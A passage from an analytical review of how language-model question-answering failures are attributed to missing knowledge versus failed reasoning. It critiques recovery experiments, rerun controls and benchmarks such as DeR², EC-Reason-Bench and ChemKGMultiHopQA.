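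Some of the 83 losses may be noise, since Diehl and Lim did not rerun the correctly answered questions unchanged. If right answers flip as often as the wrong ones did in the control, about 17 of the 1,260 would have changed anyway, and the extra text would have caused the other 66 or so losses.

### How much the rerun control rules out

The final call ran at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, so few answers should change on a rerun. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, repeated one answering step without random sampling on two Qwen3 models and got the same answer on between 93.5% and 98.7% of questions. The 1.36% figure is therefore low largely because of the temperature setting.

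Reruns recover much more when results vary more by chance. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a model failed to fix a Python bug in 181 of 449 attempts, and a plain retry fixed 29.8% of those failures. The rate ranged from 17% to 46% across three batches of software projects. *MASIF* (2026) studied teams of models working together. It replayed failed runs from a step that looked faulty, once with that step corrected and once with nothing changed. In one setting, on mathematics problems, the unchanged replay rescued 42.1% of the failures and the correction brought no clear further benefit, though it would have looked successful without the unchanged replay for comparison. In four of the seven settings, the correction rescued substantially more runs than the unchanged replay.

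*ReplayRCA* (2026) builds the subtraction into its score. To judge a proposed correction to an agent's run (an agent is a model that acts through tools), it restores the state just before the step in question and computes

score = (share of successes with the corrected step) − (share of successes with the original step)

Both shares come from the same number of fresh continuations. Subtracting the second, which the paper calls a paired placebo, corrects for the agent's chance of recovering by itself and for any effect of the restart. The same subtraction for Diehl and Lim gives 26.84 − 1.36, or about 25.5 percentage points.

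The subtraction does not remove the effect of simply adding text, because a plain rerun adds none. The design of *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) would separate that effect from the effect of the facts. It restarts a model three times from the same saved point in a conversation, with the same random seed. The model receives a tool's reply that undermines its claim in one run, a reply that supports it in another, and a reply with no information in the third. The replies have the same format and length, so any difference in the outcome must come from their content.

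Pagadala and colleagues provide the best available estimate of the effect of irrelevant text. In a small study with nine questions and five models, passages without the answer produced one right response in 180, with and without the model's earlier guess in the prompt. Their main experiment gave a similar result. When the prompt stated the earlier answer confidently, subtracting the reported gain from the reported accuracy leaves less than 1% right with neutral passages for each of the four models. But those questions are very hard to get right by accident, whereas HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, on which an irrelevant paragraph could have a larger effect. Irrelevant text seems unlikely to account for more than a small part of the 25 points, though Diehl and Lim's data cannot confirm this.

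### What the recovered answers show

In this experiment, a "missing" passage is one the model had not read. Diehl and Lim did not ask the models these questions closed-book, so the 335 recoveries don't show that the facts were absent from the weights. In the final call, they also ask the model to cite the collected sentences, which may make it less likely to use facts from its weights.

A wrong answer may also have a cause other than an unread paragraph. Of the 2,915 requests for further reading, 49.19%, or about 1,434, were for questions with at least one marked paragraph unread. Only 1,248 such questions had a wrong answer, so at least 186 were answered correctly without all the marked paragraphs, perhaps because another paragraph contained the same fact, or because the model remembered it or guessed correctly.

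An experimenter can test whether a passage was needed by removing it as well as by supplying it. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five datasets. A typical task was to decide whether a research paper's abstract supports a scientific claim, contradicts it or does neither. The prompt contained a few worked examples and the whole document, and the model quoted the passages it relied on before giving its label. In further runs, Elbakian and Carton either pointed out the passages that human annotators had marked or cut them from the document.

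They then selected the items on which the model had quoted little of the marked evidence, whether or not the model's label was right. There were 858 of these in total across the five datasets and both models.

| | Right with the evidence supplied | Wrong with the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with the evidence hidden | 234 | 57 |
| Right with the evidence hidden | 499 | 68 |

In 567 of the 858 cases (66%), the model was right even with the marked passages cut out. Elbakian and Carton conclude that these documents contained other sufficient evidence. That is probably true of many of them, but the tasks had only two or three labels, so some of the correct answers must have been guesses. On WikiAttack, where the model decides whether a comment is a personal attack, accuracy with the evidence hidden was 53% for GPT-4 and 56% for Gemini, not much better than the 50% expected from random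 guessing. In the 291 cases where the model was wrong without the evidence, it chose the right label 80% of the time once the evidence was supplied.

A second breakdown covers only the wrong labels and counts against the usual interpretation of recovery. It includes 507 errors, again totaled across all datasets and models.

| | Right with the evidence supplied | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model had quoted little of the marked evidence | 114 | 82 |
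| Model had quoted most of it | 156 | 155 |

With the marked passages supplied, the model corrected 270 of its errors, or 53% overall. The full document had been in the prompt from the start, and in 156 of these cases the model had already found and quoted most of the marked passages, although such recoveries are usually attributed to missing knowledge. Elbakian and Carton attribute these 156 errors to confounding evidence, meaning that the model had also picked up other passages that misled it. If so, supplying the marked passages helped the model ignore the misleading ones.

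Chance could explain part of the improvement. GPT-4 ran at temperature 0.7 and Gemini at 1.0, and the study did not ask the failed questions again unchanged as a control. With so few labels to choose from, a second attempt would often have been correct even without the added passages.

The mix of errors also depends heavily on the task. In 64 of the 109 errors on HealthFC, a set of medical claims, the model had missed the evidence and answered correctly once given it. On WikiAttack this was true of 5 of the 165 errors, and in 85 others the model had quoted the evidence and stayed wrong when given it again. Those 85 fit the description of a reasoning failure fairly well, although people also disagree about what counts as a personal attack.

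### The answers that stayed wrong

After Diehl and Lim added the unread paragraphs, 913 answers still failed exact match. Some of these failures come from the scoring. If a model's wording never matches the reference for a question, the question fails with or without the added paragraphs, even if the answer is correct. Selecting failures by exact match therefore makes such questions more common among the failures than in the full set.

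The published average F1 over all 1,248 answers is 49.73. The 335 recovered answers have an F1 of 100, so the other 913 must average about 31, which means at least 286 of them share a word with the reference. Many will still be wrong, as "Eleanor de Bohun" was for Humphrey's aunt, but not all are far off.

Li and colleagues scored answers by exact match and by a looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. With only the gold paragraphs in the prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 56.0% by exact match and 69.2% by the looser rule on HotpotQA, and 48.3% and 58.7% on MuSiQue. About 30% of its exact-match failures on HotpotQA and 20% on MuSiQue therefore contained the reference answer. The looser rule can accept answers that should fail, such as one that names two candidates. If the same shares held for Diehl and Lim's models, around 190 of their 825 unrecovered answers on these two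 benchmarks would contain the reference answer.

The problem may also lie in the evidence. Of the 913 answers, 548 are to questions from MuSiQue, whose gold paragraphs sometimes omit a fact needed to reach the answer. The model also saw the added paragraphs alongside the others it had chosen to read, and distractors can lower scores. When Diehl and Lim put all ten paragraphs of each 2WikiMultiHopQA question in the prompt, F1 was 5.6 points lower for Haiku 4.5 and 6.2 points lower for GPT-4.1 Mini than with the paragraphs the models had selected.

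Other failures depend on the prompt, as with Humphrey's aunt. Diehl and Lim ran their method on HotpotQA with a search over 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs, and in 909 runs GPT-4.1 Mini submitted an answer while it was still reading. The fresh final call, with the same collected text and no new facts, turned 254 wrong answers into exact matches and lost 33 right ones. Diehl and Lim point out that some of these changes may be only in wording. Still, the ordinary rerun's 1.36% would not have led anyone to expect that a different prompt could change so many answers.

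How a model uses its old reasoning has an even larger effect. Li and colleagues first gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, only the distractors for 2,000 HotpotQA questions and saved the reasoning it wrote. They then replaced the distractors with the gold paragraphs and had it answer again in different ways. The results below are for the 1,578 questions it had failed under both methods of answering from the saved reasoning.

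| How the model answered with the gold paragraphs | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Continued directly from its old reasoning | 4.1% |
| Received its old reasoning as text in a new request | 32.4% |
| Wrote new reasoning from the gold paragraphs | about 50% |

The model, questions and facts were the same throughout. An experimenter who used only the first procedure would have attributed 96% of the failures to bad reasoning, yet in about half of the cases the model could do the reasoning when it started afresh. The attribution is still right in a sense, because the model stuck to a conclusion that the new text should have overturned.

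Diehl and Lim's final call also starts without the old reasoning, but their recovery rate on HotpotQA was only 29%. The lower rate doesn't show that their models reason worse, because the two studies selected failed questions differently. Li and colleagues began with no gold paragraphs, so their model failed about four-fifths of the questions, including many that were easy once it had the facts. Diehl and Lim's failures came after the model had read the paragraphs it picked as most useful, so a larger share of them may be questions with awkward wording or faulty evidence.

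Even supplying the correct answer doesn't fix every failure. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 81 trivia questions incorrectly and was wrong again when pressed. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none of them, and continued pressing in the same chat had corrected three by the tenth turn. When a message in the chat contained the correct answer, the model got between 75% and 95% right, depending on how the message was phrased. The remaining 5% to 25% can't be failures to combine facts, because the message already contained the answer.

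## Benchmarks that ask each question with different amounts of evidence

Diehl and Lim took the questions a model had failed and added one kind of evidence to each. A benchmark can instead test every question under several fixed conditions, from no evidence to gold evidence mixed with distractors, and name the gaps between the scores. This design doesn't select questions by the tested model's failures, so lucky and unlucky answers roughly cancel, and it shows harm from the added evidence as well as recovery. But papers usually report its results as one average per condition, and two averages give only bounds on the recovery rate.

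### Four conditions in DeR²

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this design to research-level questions in theoretical science in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*. Most of them work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's parent company, and some at M-A-P, a non-profit research community. Their benchmark, DeR², draws each question from a theoretical paper published between 2023 and 2025. Each question comes with an answer, a list of the concepts needed to reach it (definitions, theorems and formulas), a reference line of reasoning, and an average of 6.5 documents.

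The 81 annotators were doctoral students at leading Chinese universities. Each worked only in their own field and earned 2,500 yuan (about $350) per question. Annotators with at least three accepted questions could review others' work. Reviewers checked that each answer was unique, that the reference reasoning used every concept on the list, and that no document revealed the answer.

Fourteen models then answered the questions under four conditions:

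- the question only;
- the question and the concept list;
- the question and the relevant documents, which contain the concepts;
- the question and the full set, which adds distractors to the relevant documents.

The table gives the average scores out of 100 and four individual cases.

| | Question only | Concepts | Relevant documents | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
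| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |

Ying and colleagues name three gaps in scores. *Knowledge loss* is the gap between scores with the concepts supplied and scores with the question alone, 19.5 points on average. *Retrieval loss* is the gap between supplying the concepts and supplying the relevant documents, 12.5 points. *Noise-induced loss* is the gap between supplying the relevant documents and supplying the full set, 11.7 points.

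The paper also uses "retrieval loss" for the whole gap between scores with the concepts and scores with the full set, which averages 24.2 points. The definition changes how models compare. Measured against the relevant documents, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same retrieval loss (12.4 and 12.6 points). Measured against the full set, GPT-5.2 loses 12.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro loses 27.2.

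These gaps only bound the recovery rate. With the concepts, GPT-5.2 gained 18 of the 34.2 points it had missed, so its recovery rate was at least 53%. This lower bound ranges from 37% to 54% across the 14 models. The upper bound is 100% for all of them, because they already scored so high without evidence. With the relevant documents, the lower bound for GPT-5.2 is only 16%.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2 without documents and 10.5 points lower with the full set, so it lost at least 16% of what it had earned without documents. The averages don't show whether the full set also helped it recover any of the points it had missed. Twelve of the 14 models, all but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored lower with the full set than without documents.

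These figures are the percentage of available credit earned, not the percentage of answers that were correct. The paper calls its scores accuracy, but its grading instructions have a model score each answer between 0 and 1, with partial credit for partly right answers and some weight on the quality of the reasoning.

### What else changes with the evidence

The concept list can supply more than facts. One question concerns "bumblebee gravity", a variant of general relativity with an extra vector field. It asks for a function A(r) that describes how time slows near a black hole when there is "an external coupled matter field". With the full set, Gemini 3 Pro answered 1 − 2M/r, the solution for empty space. The reference answer has a further term for electric charge:

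A(r) = 1 − 2M/r + 2(1 + ℓ)q² / ((2 + ℓ)r²)

Here M is the mass of the black hole, q is its charge, and ℓ measures the influence of the extra field. The question never mentions charge and doesn't say that the matter field is electromagnetic. The concept list does. It also gives the electric potential, q/r, the relation S = (1 + ℓ)/A between A and the other unknown function, and the equation to solve. Substituting the potential and the relation into that equation leaves

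A″ + 2A′/r = 4(1 + ℓ)q² / ((2 + ℓ)r⁴)

which takes two integrations. A model that recovers here has received a missing part of the question and most of the derivation along with the facts. Another question asks for the running time of an algorithm for learning a type of neural network layer. Its six concepts describe the algorithm step by step, and they include how the search grows with the number of components in the layer. In such cases the list leaks steps of the solution, so part of the 19.5-point "knowledge loss" is reasoning that the list did for the model.

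The two document conditions differ from the other two in procedure and instructions as well as content. The model starts with no text, uses a tool to list the files and open them one at a time, and decides when it has read enough. Its prompt also includes instructions, absent from the other conditions, not to guess and to cite the documents for each claim. Such instructions can lower scores by themselves, as *In RAG We Trust?* found with a model told to answer only from the supplied text.

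Ying and colleagues also cut long texts to 30,000 characters by keeping the first and last 15,000, so a theorem in the middle of a long paper is lost, while the reference list at the end may survive. On the bumblebee question, Gemini's reasoning included a remark that the text it had fetched lacked a derivation.

Ying and colleagues attribute the low full-set scores mainly to a failure to switch from remembered knowledge to supplied evidence. That may be partly right, but a model could also score lower without any such failure if it has no access to the middle of a paper and is instructed not to guess. The four averages aren't enough to separate these causes.

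### Questions chosen because models failed them

Before accepting a question, annotators tested it on a model without internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1 or ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. The model had to fail three times when given only the question. When also given the concepts, it had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts. If it succeeded all three times, the annotator could make the question harder by changing its wording or its concept list, or could test the model with documents instead of the concepts and keep the question if it failed at least twice.

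DeR²'s main selection rule builds part of the recovery into the benchmark. It kept a question only if the screening model never answered it correctly without the concepts and did so in one or two of three attempts with them. The model's recovery rate on those attempts therefore had to fall between 33% and 67%, regardless of the subject or how well the model reasoned. The rule also excluded questions that the model never answered correctly even with the concepts, many of which would usually count as reasoning failures. DeR² therefore can't show how often a missing concept is why a model fails a research question.

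Most of the 14 tested models weren't used in the screening, so it doesn't fix their scores in the same way. But models tend to find the same questions hard, so some of the built-in recovery probably carries over to them.

Lucky screening results are a smaller concern. Suppose the concepts make no difference to a question, and the model has the same chance p of success on every attempt. The chance of three failures without the concepts is (1 − p)³, and the chance of mixed results with them is 3p(1 − p). The question therefore passes with probability

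(1 − p)³ × 3p(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p)⁴

This peaks at 24.6%, when p is 0.2. Reviewers repeated the screening, so at most about 6% of such questions would pass both times.

The rule also means that each accepted question's list of concepts is probably sufficient, because the screening model answered the question correctly from those concepts at least once. A wrong answer with the concepts is therefore better evidence of failed reasoning than a wrong answer on MuSiQue, where the gold paragraphs often leave out needed information.

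### Scores above 50 without any evidence

The average score of 55.9 with the question alone is surprisingly high, given that the screening required three failures. Newer models may have learned from the source papers in training, or they may be able to derive results that the screening models could not. But new knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Doubao 1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 belong to the same families as the screening models and scored 50.6 and 52.2.

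Partial credit probably accounts for some of the difference. The grading instructions give half a mark to an answer that captures the core idea but contains noticeable factual errors, and a quarter of a mark even to some answers that are fundamentally incorrect. A model that earned half a mark on every question would score 50 without answering any of them fully correctly. An annotator deciding whether a screening attempt was correct may well have been stricter.

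The models may also have reached answers without using the listed concepts. Ying and colleagues used Doubao 1.6 to compare the written reasoning of five models with the lists. With the question alone, the models used about 28% of the listed concepts, although their average score was 55.2. With the list in the prompt, they used about 69%.

The score without evidence therefore mixes recall with derivation, guessing and partial credit, although the benchmark labels it "parametric knowledge". The recovery rate covers only the points a model missed without evidence. GPT-5.2 missed 34.2 points and Claude Opus 4.1 missed 50.7, possibly on quite different questions.

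### Labels for the errors that remained

Ying and colleagues also had Doubao 1.6 diagnose wrong answers from the same five models. They describe a sample of 50 wrong answers per model in each condition, or 250 per condition. Doubao compared each answer with the reference concepts and reasoning and gave it up to two of four labels. The counts below are totals across the five models.

| Label | Question only | Concepts | Relevant documents | Full set |
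|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing core concept | 197 | 46 | 170 | 201 |
| Error in the reasoning process | 194 | 42 | 185 | 201 |
| Misunderstood or misused concept | 13 | 18 | 20 | 35 |
| Numerical or formal error | 16 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The labels don't separate missing knowledge from bad reasoning, because they overlap. When models were given only the question, at least 141 of the 250 answers received both of the common labels (197 + 194 − 250 = 141). A model may have lacked a fact and would have reasoned badly even with it, or Doubao may have given both labels to a single mistake.

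The column for concepts is harder to interpret. It contains 108 labels for what should be 250 answers, so either the sample was smaller or many answers received no label. Ying and colleagues describe these remaining failures as mostly procedural, but the most common label is "missing core concept". Because the prompt in this condition listed every core concept, that label can only mean that the model didn't use a concept or that Doubao didn't recognise it in the reasoning.

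An error by DeepSeek-V3.1 illustrates the confusion. The model had to find how many equations a certain method produces for a problem about permutations (reorderings of a list of numbers). It had the concept list, which described how the method builds its equations, but it counted the places in three permutations where a number is followed by a smaller one and answered with the total, 4. The correct answer was 7. The published diagnosis is "hallucinatory reasoning due to lack of core concepts", but the relevant concepts were in the prompt, so under the usual reading this would be failed reasoning.

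Doubao 1.6 also graded the answers and was apparently one of the 14 models tested. It doesn't seem to have inflated its own score, since only Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower when given only the question. But if it got some theoretical physics wrong, the mistake could affect both the score and the diagnosis.

### Later DeR² scores

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) adds results for models missing from the original study, including Claude Opus 4.5 (60.4), Seed2.0 Pro (58.2) and GPT-5 mini (50.3). It gives only one score per model and doesn't specify the condition, so readers can't use these scores to calculate even a bound on recovery.

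The new scores also make the original ones harder to interpret. The card describes DeR² as a test of using "noisy long-form technical documents", which suggests that it used the full set. Gemini 3 Flash has the same score as in the original full-set condition, 66.0. But Gemini 3 Pro now has 66.1 instead of 53.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 58.9 instead of 45.2. Both are much closer to their original scores with the relevant documents alone (68.3 and 59.1). The comparison means little unless the card used the full set. If it did, a change in the test setup removed most of the drop that the documents had seemed to cause in these two models' scores.

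A later results page from ByteDance Seed, which covers GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, no longer lists DeR². The results for all four conditions therefore describe models from 2025, and the drop in scores with the full set may not apply to current models.

### When the supplied facts contain the answer

Supplied information had a much larger effect in EC-Reason-Bench, a test of enzyme classification. Biologists give each enzyme a four-part code, called an EC number, that describes the reaction it speeds up. In the code 1.1.5.4, for instance, the first number identifies one of seven broad classes of reaction, and the full code identifies one of 4,963 specific types. In *Knowledge before Reasoning*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the codes of 1,349 enzymes.

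In the closed-book settings, a model received the enzyme's amino acid sequence and some properties calculated from it. In the open-book settings, it also had access to similar enzymes from a database, with their EC numbers and a measure of similarity. Li, Jin and colleagues combined these conditions with several ways of answering: writing the EC number directly, choosing it level by level from lists of options, reasoning through the chemistry in a fixed order, or taking a vote among three attempts. In one open-book setting, the model chose which database searches to use.

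Average accuracy for the complete code was 4–6% in the closed-book settings and 69–73% in the open-book ones. The choice of model or method mattered much less. Within each open-book setting, the five models were less than six percentage points apart, except that GLM-5.2 fell behind when it had to follow the fixed order of reasoning.

Because the models answered so few questions correctly without evidence, the average scores confine the recovery rate, R, to a narrow range. When the models wrote the code directly, average accuracy rose from 6.0% to 72.0%, which puts R between 70% and 77%. For DeR², the same calculation, using the average scores with the question alone and with the concepts, gives a range from 44% to 100%. Each setting ran only once, with no rerun control, but luck can't matter much here. If the models' success rates follow the distribution Wang found on other benchmarks, a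 rerun would recover about 3% of the failures.

Yet this high recovery rate is almost no evidence of reasoning. As Li, Jin and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence "puts the answer in the context", because similar enzymes often have the same EC number. For one enzyme, GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 1.3.1.34 without evidence. It then searched a database once, found three relatives that all had the EC number 1.1.5.4, and correctly gave that number.

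Li, Jin and colleagues tested a program that copies a code without using a language model. It took a vote among the best matches from two standard sequence searches. The table compares the program's accuracy with the five models' average accuracy under the two most accurate methods.

| Enzymes | Number | Vote without a model | Model chooses its searches | Model votes among three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
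| Less than 30% similar to the database | 432 | 61.8% | 63.4% | 62.1% |
| 30–50% similar | 560 | 81.6% | 81.7% | 82.3% |
| Codes corrected by experiment | 148 | 37.2% | 49.9% | 43.2% |
| More than one correct code | 209 | 93.8% | 84.8% | 90.6% |
| All | 1,349 | 72.3% | 72.8% | 72.8% |

Overall, the models were only half a percentage point better than the vote. On enzymes whose codes had been corrected by experiment, similar enzymes in the database often carried outdated codes. The models that chose their own searches got about 19 more of these right than the vote did, so they were doing more than copying. The same models got about 19 fewer right than the vote on enzymes with several correct codes, mostly because they chose a wrong branch or declined to answer when the evidence supported different answers.

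Li, Jin and colleagues conclude that the models contribute by deciding between conflicting pieces of evidence, but the lists of options may also explain some of the improvement. GPT-5.5 got 56 of the 148 corrected enzymes right when it wrote the code directly from the evidence, while the vote got 55. GPT-5.5 got 66 right when it chose from lists, and 76 when it also chose its own searches. The lists held about ten options at each level and always included the correct one if the model had made no earlier mistake. Half of GPT-5.5's improvement over writing the code directly therefore came with a format that also narrowed down the answer. These differences of ten enzymes are also small enough that a second run might change them noticeably.

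The unrecovered answers are also a poor measure of reasoning, because most of them probably reflect evidence that was absent or wrong. For 24% of all enzymes, none of the available searches had a correct code in its top result. Models that wrote the code directly from the evidence were wrong only slightly more often, 28% of the time. They were also about three times as accurate on enzymes with the closest relatives in the database as on those with the most distant.

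A vote without a model is a useful control for any recovery test in which the evidence might contain the answer. Only recoveries beyond those the vote achieves need to be explained by reasoning. DeR² would need a different control because its documents don't state the answer, such as removing the concepts that contain steps of the derivation and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

### Scores with and without tools

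Developers often publish a model's scores on the same test with and without tools, which looks like a recovery test with two conditions. ByteDance Seed's results page, *Seed2.0*, does this for the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many fields. Seed2.0 Pro scored 32.4% without tools and 54.2% as a search agent, and GPT-5.2 scored 29.9% and 45.5%. The formula for the lower bound on R would give 32% for Seed2.0 Pro and 22% for GPT-5.2.

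But tools do more than supply facts. If a model can run code, the computer may do a calculation that the model would otherwise have had to do itself, and a search may return a worked solution, so a gain doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge. A model may also gain nothing because it searched badly, even though it could have reasoned correctly from the right page. The two scores for a competitor's model may also come from different setups, because on its tests of agents ByteDance Seed reports the higher of its own result and the developer's. To turn such a comparison into a recovery test, an experimenter would have to save the facts that the search found and give them to the same model in a fresh prompt, without tools.

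## Whether gold evidence shows the best a model can do

When a model answers wrongly with every necessary passage in its prompt, researchers usually conclude that it failed to reason. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which introduced the benchmark that Pagadala and colleagues used, draws this conclusion about GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning phase. GPT-4.1 got 14.58% of the questions right with a keyword search and 93.49% with all the labelled documents in its prompt. Annotators confirmed that the documents were enough to answer the remaining 6.51%, so the paper attributes these errors solely to a "failure to reason correctly".

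The conclusion is less certain for the other model in that test, Qwen3-32B. It scored 83.25% with the labelled documents, which leaves about 139 errors. In 50 of those, the documents were too long for the model to process, so more than a third of its apparent reasoning failures had a different cause.

Even when the passages fit and are sufficient, the verdict depends on a model doing its best when given all the gold evidence at once. In a study of chemistry questions, all eleven models did better with a different method.

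### Three ways to ask the same chemistry questions

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, by Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, uses 1,186 questions of one to four hops from the ChemKGMultiHopQA benchmark. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues introduced the benchmark, then with 971 questions, in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They used language models to extract pairs of related substances or processes from the introductions of chemistry preprints, link the pairs into chains, and write a question for each chain.

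One question asks which process uses the simplest carboxylic acid, a product of carbon dioxide, as a safe substitute for carbon monoxide gas. The chain goes from carbon dioxide to formic acid to the answer, carbonylation reactions.

The links came from the gold passages, so these passages contain the path to the answer by construction. Models still made mistakes when given them, and Khodadad and colleagues concluded that even full context "does not eliminate reasoning errors".

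Astaraki and colleagues asked each question with no context, with all the gold passages at once, and with a search directed by the model itself. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | No context | Gold passages at once | Search in up to five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 11 models | 37.2 | 69.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 82.0 |
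| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

All eleven models, which date from 2024 and 2025, scored higher with the search than with the gold passages, by between 2.7 points (Mistral Large) and 25.6 points (GPT-4o). GPT-4o got 44% of its answers wrong with the gold passages (the middle column), and the usual reading would attribute those errors to failed reasoning. It got only 18% wrong when it had to find the passages itself.

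The exact scores depend on which questions the benchmark includes. On the earlier set of 971 questions, GPT-4o scored 68.8% with the gold passages, 12 points higher than on the larger set. Khodadad and colleagues had dropped questions that every model missed from the earlier set, which may explain part of the difference.

### How a search can beat the gold passages

The first search uses the full question and returns ten passages from a collection of chemistry texts. The model writes a partial answer, then either finishes or searches again with a narrower question about the next link. For the carbonylation question, it might first establish that the substance is formic acid and then look for reactions that use it in place of carbon monoxide. Each new prompt contains the ten latest passages, up to two of the best passages from each earlier step, and the model's previous queries and partial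 answers. After at most five searches, the model must answer from the passages.

Astaraki and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call synchronisation. Each search follows from the reasoning so far, the model handles only a few passages at a time, and it can drop an early guess that turns out badly. Their direct evidence is ambiguous. In 47.2% of GPT-4o's second searches, the query mentioned none of the key substances from the preceding partial answer. They interpret this as self-correction, although they had defined the measure as a sign that the model was losing track.

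The length of the gold passages is unlikely to be the main reason some questions were solved only by the search. Accuracy with gold passages was about 80% when they were very short and fell slightly as they got longer, but the questions that only the search solved were not concentrated among those with the longest passages.

The search has other advantages unrelated to timing, such as finding text that the gold passages lack. Khodadad and colleagues list four supporting facts for the carbonylation example, but the two passages printed with the question omit one of them, that formic acid is the simplest carboxylic acid. Any strong model knows that fact, but other questions may depend on more obscure descriptions. A search could well find these, because the benchmark draws on Wikipedia and the chemical database PubChem as well as the preprints.

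The scoring may also favor answers given after a search. The judge is told to accept a whole paragraph of explanation if it explicitly names the expected substance, and a longer answer has more chances to include the right name. Answers after a search could include explanations, whereas GPT-4o's answers from the gold passages averaged ten tokens.

However, the largest difference is in how much the model writes before it answers. GPT-4o produced about 449 tokens per question with the search, compared with ten with the gold passages.

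### Written reasoning over the same passages

To separate this effect from the search, Astaraki and colleagues gave three models the gold passages again and asked for a chain of thought. They instructed each model to break the question into single-hop questions, answer each one from the passages, and check the results before giving a final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the minimum recovery rate, (A1 − A0)/(1 − A0), in brackets.

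| | Gold passages, original prompt | Gold passages, written reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 (35%) | 78.1 (68%) | 82.0 (73%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1 (49%) | 81.5 (70%) | 84.5 (75%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3 (56%) | 83.2 (72%) | 86.1 (77%) |

GPT-4o's minimum recovery rate nearly doubled when it wrote out its reasoning, even though the evidence was the same. Of the 518 questions it had got wrong with the gold passages, it must have got at least 258 right this way. So it was wrong to conclude that the model could not combine the facts in those questions.

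The thinking version of Claude 3.7 also gained ten points, although it already wrote about 715 tokens per question with the original prompt. The instruction to split up the question may therefore have helped as much as the opportunity to write.

Written reasoning closed 78% to 85% of the gap between the gold passages and the search, leaving a gap of 46 questions for GPT-4o and about 35 for each version of Claude. Astaraki and colleagues argue that more writing can't explain the remaining gap, because the standard Claude wrote more with the gold passages (910 tokens) than with the search (715) and still scored lower. That is a fair argument against length alone, but extra passages and more lenient scoring could easily account for three or four points.

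A ten-token answer is a handicap because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and whatever it has written becomes input for the next one. If GPT-4o has to begin with "carbonylation", it must identify formic acid and find the reaction that uses it before it has written anything.

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, offer a more formal account. They derive the limit

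accuracy ≤ min(1, (C + 1)/β)

where C is the amount of information the model's output can carry, in bits, and β is the amount the task demands. When β exceeds C + 1, perfect accuracy is impossible. But they define β as the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the context are known. If the gold passages settle the answer, that uncertainty is zero and the formula sets no limit at all. The version above applies only if the context leaves all the candidate answers about equally likely, which is the opposite of what gold evidence is supposed to do. Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. On synthetic multi-hop questions, two Qwen3 models did better when they answered one hop per call, with the earlier reasoning removed each time, than when they answered in a single pass.

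### The missing condition

GPT-4o scored 35% when it answered briefly from memory and 68% when it reasoned in writing over the passages. Its answers from memory averaged nine tokens, and Astaraki and colleagues don't report a test in which it reasoned in writing without the passages. Written reasoning alone might have corrected some of the answers it got wrong from memory. The 68% therefore reflects the effects of both the evidence and the written reasoning.

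Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, shows that a mismatch of this kind can mislead. Canedo first compared models given correct facts and an instruction to use only those facts with models given neither. The facts seemed to hurt performance on three- and four-hop questions. When both conditions included the instruction, the facts helped on questions of up to three hops, and the result for four hops was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the first finding. The bias in the chemistry study runs the other way, because the condition with the evidence also received the extra help.

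The error is probably small here. The closest available comparison is between the two versions of Claude 3.7, and the thinking version scored only 2.3 points higher without context (39.8% against 37.5%). If written reasoning had helped GPT-4o as much, its minimum recovery rate would be 66% instead of 68%. A ten-point gain would leave it at 62%. The rate would fall back to 35% only if written reasoning alone had raised GPT-4o's no-context accuracy from 32% to 66%.

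But the effect varies with the questions. On chemistry questions from HotpotQA, which rely on Wikipedia, Khodadad and colleagues found that thinking raised Claude 3.7's accuracy without context from 58.3% to 65.3%. Reasoning from memory helps more when the model already knows the facts, so the control matters most on the familiar benchmarks that researchers use most often.

### Gains and losses on individual questions

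Astaraki and colleagues also sorted each model's questions into four groups: those it answered from memory, those it failed from memory but answered with the gold passages, those it answered only with the search, and those it never answered. Questions answered only with the search made up 27.8% of the total for GPT-4o, 25.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and 13.8% for Mistral Large. Questions never answered made up about 7–8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 11–18% for GPT-4o, Llama and Grok 4 Fast.

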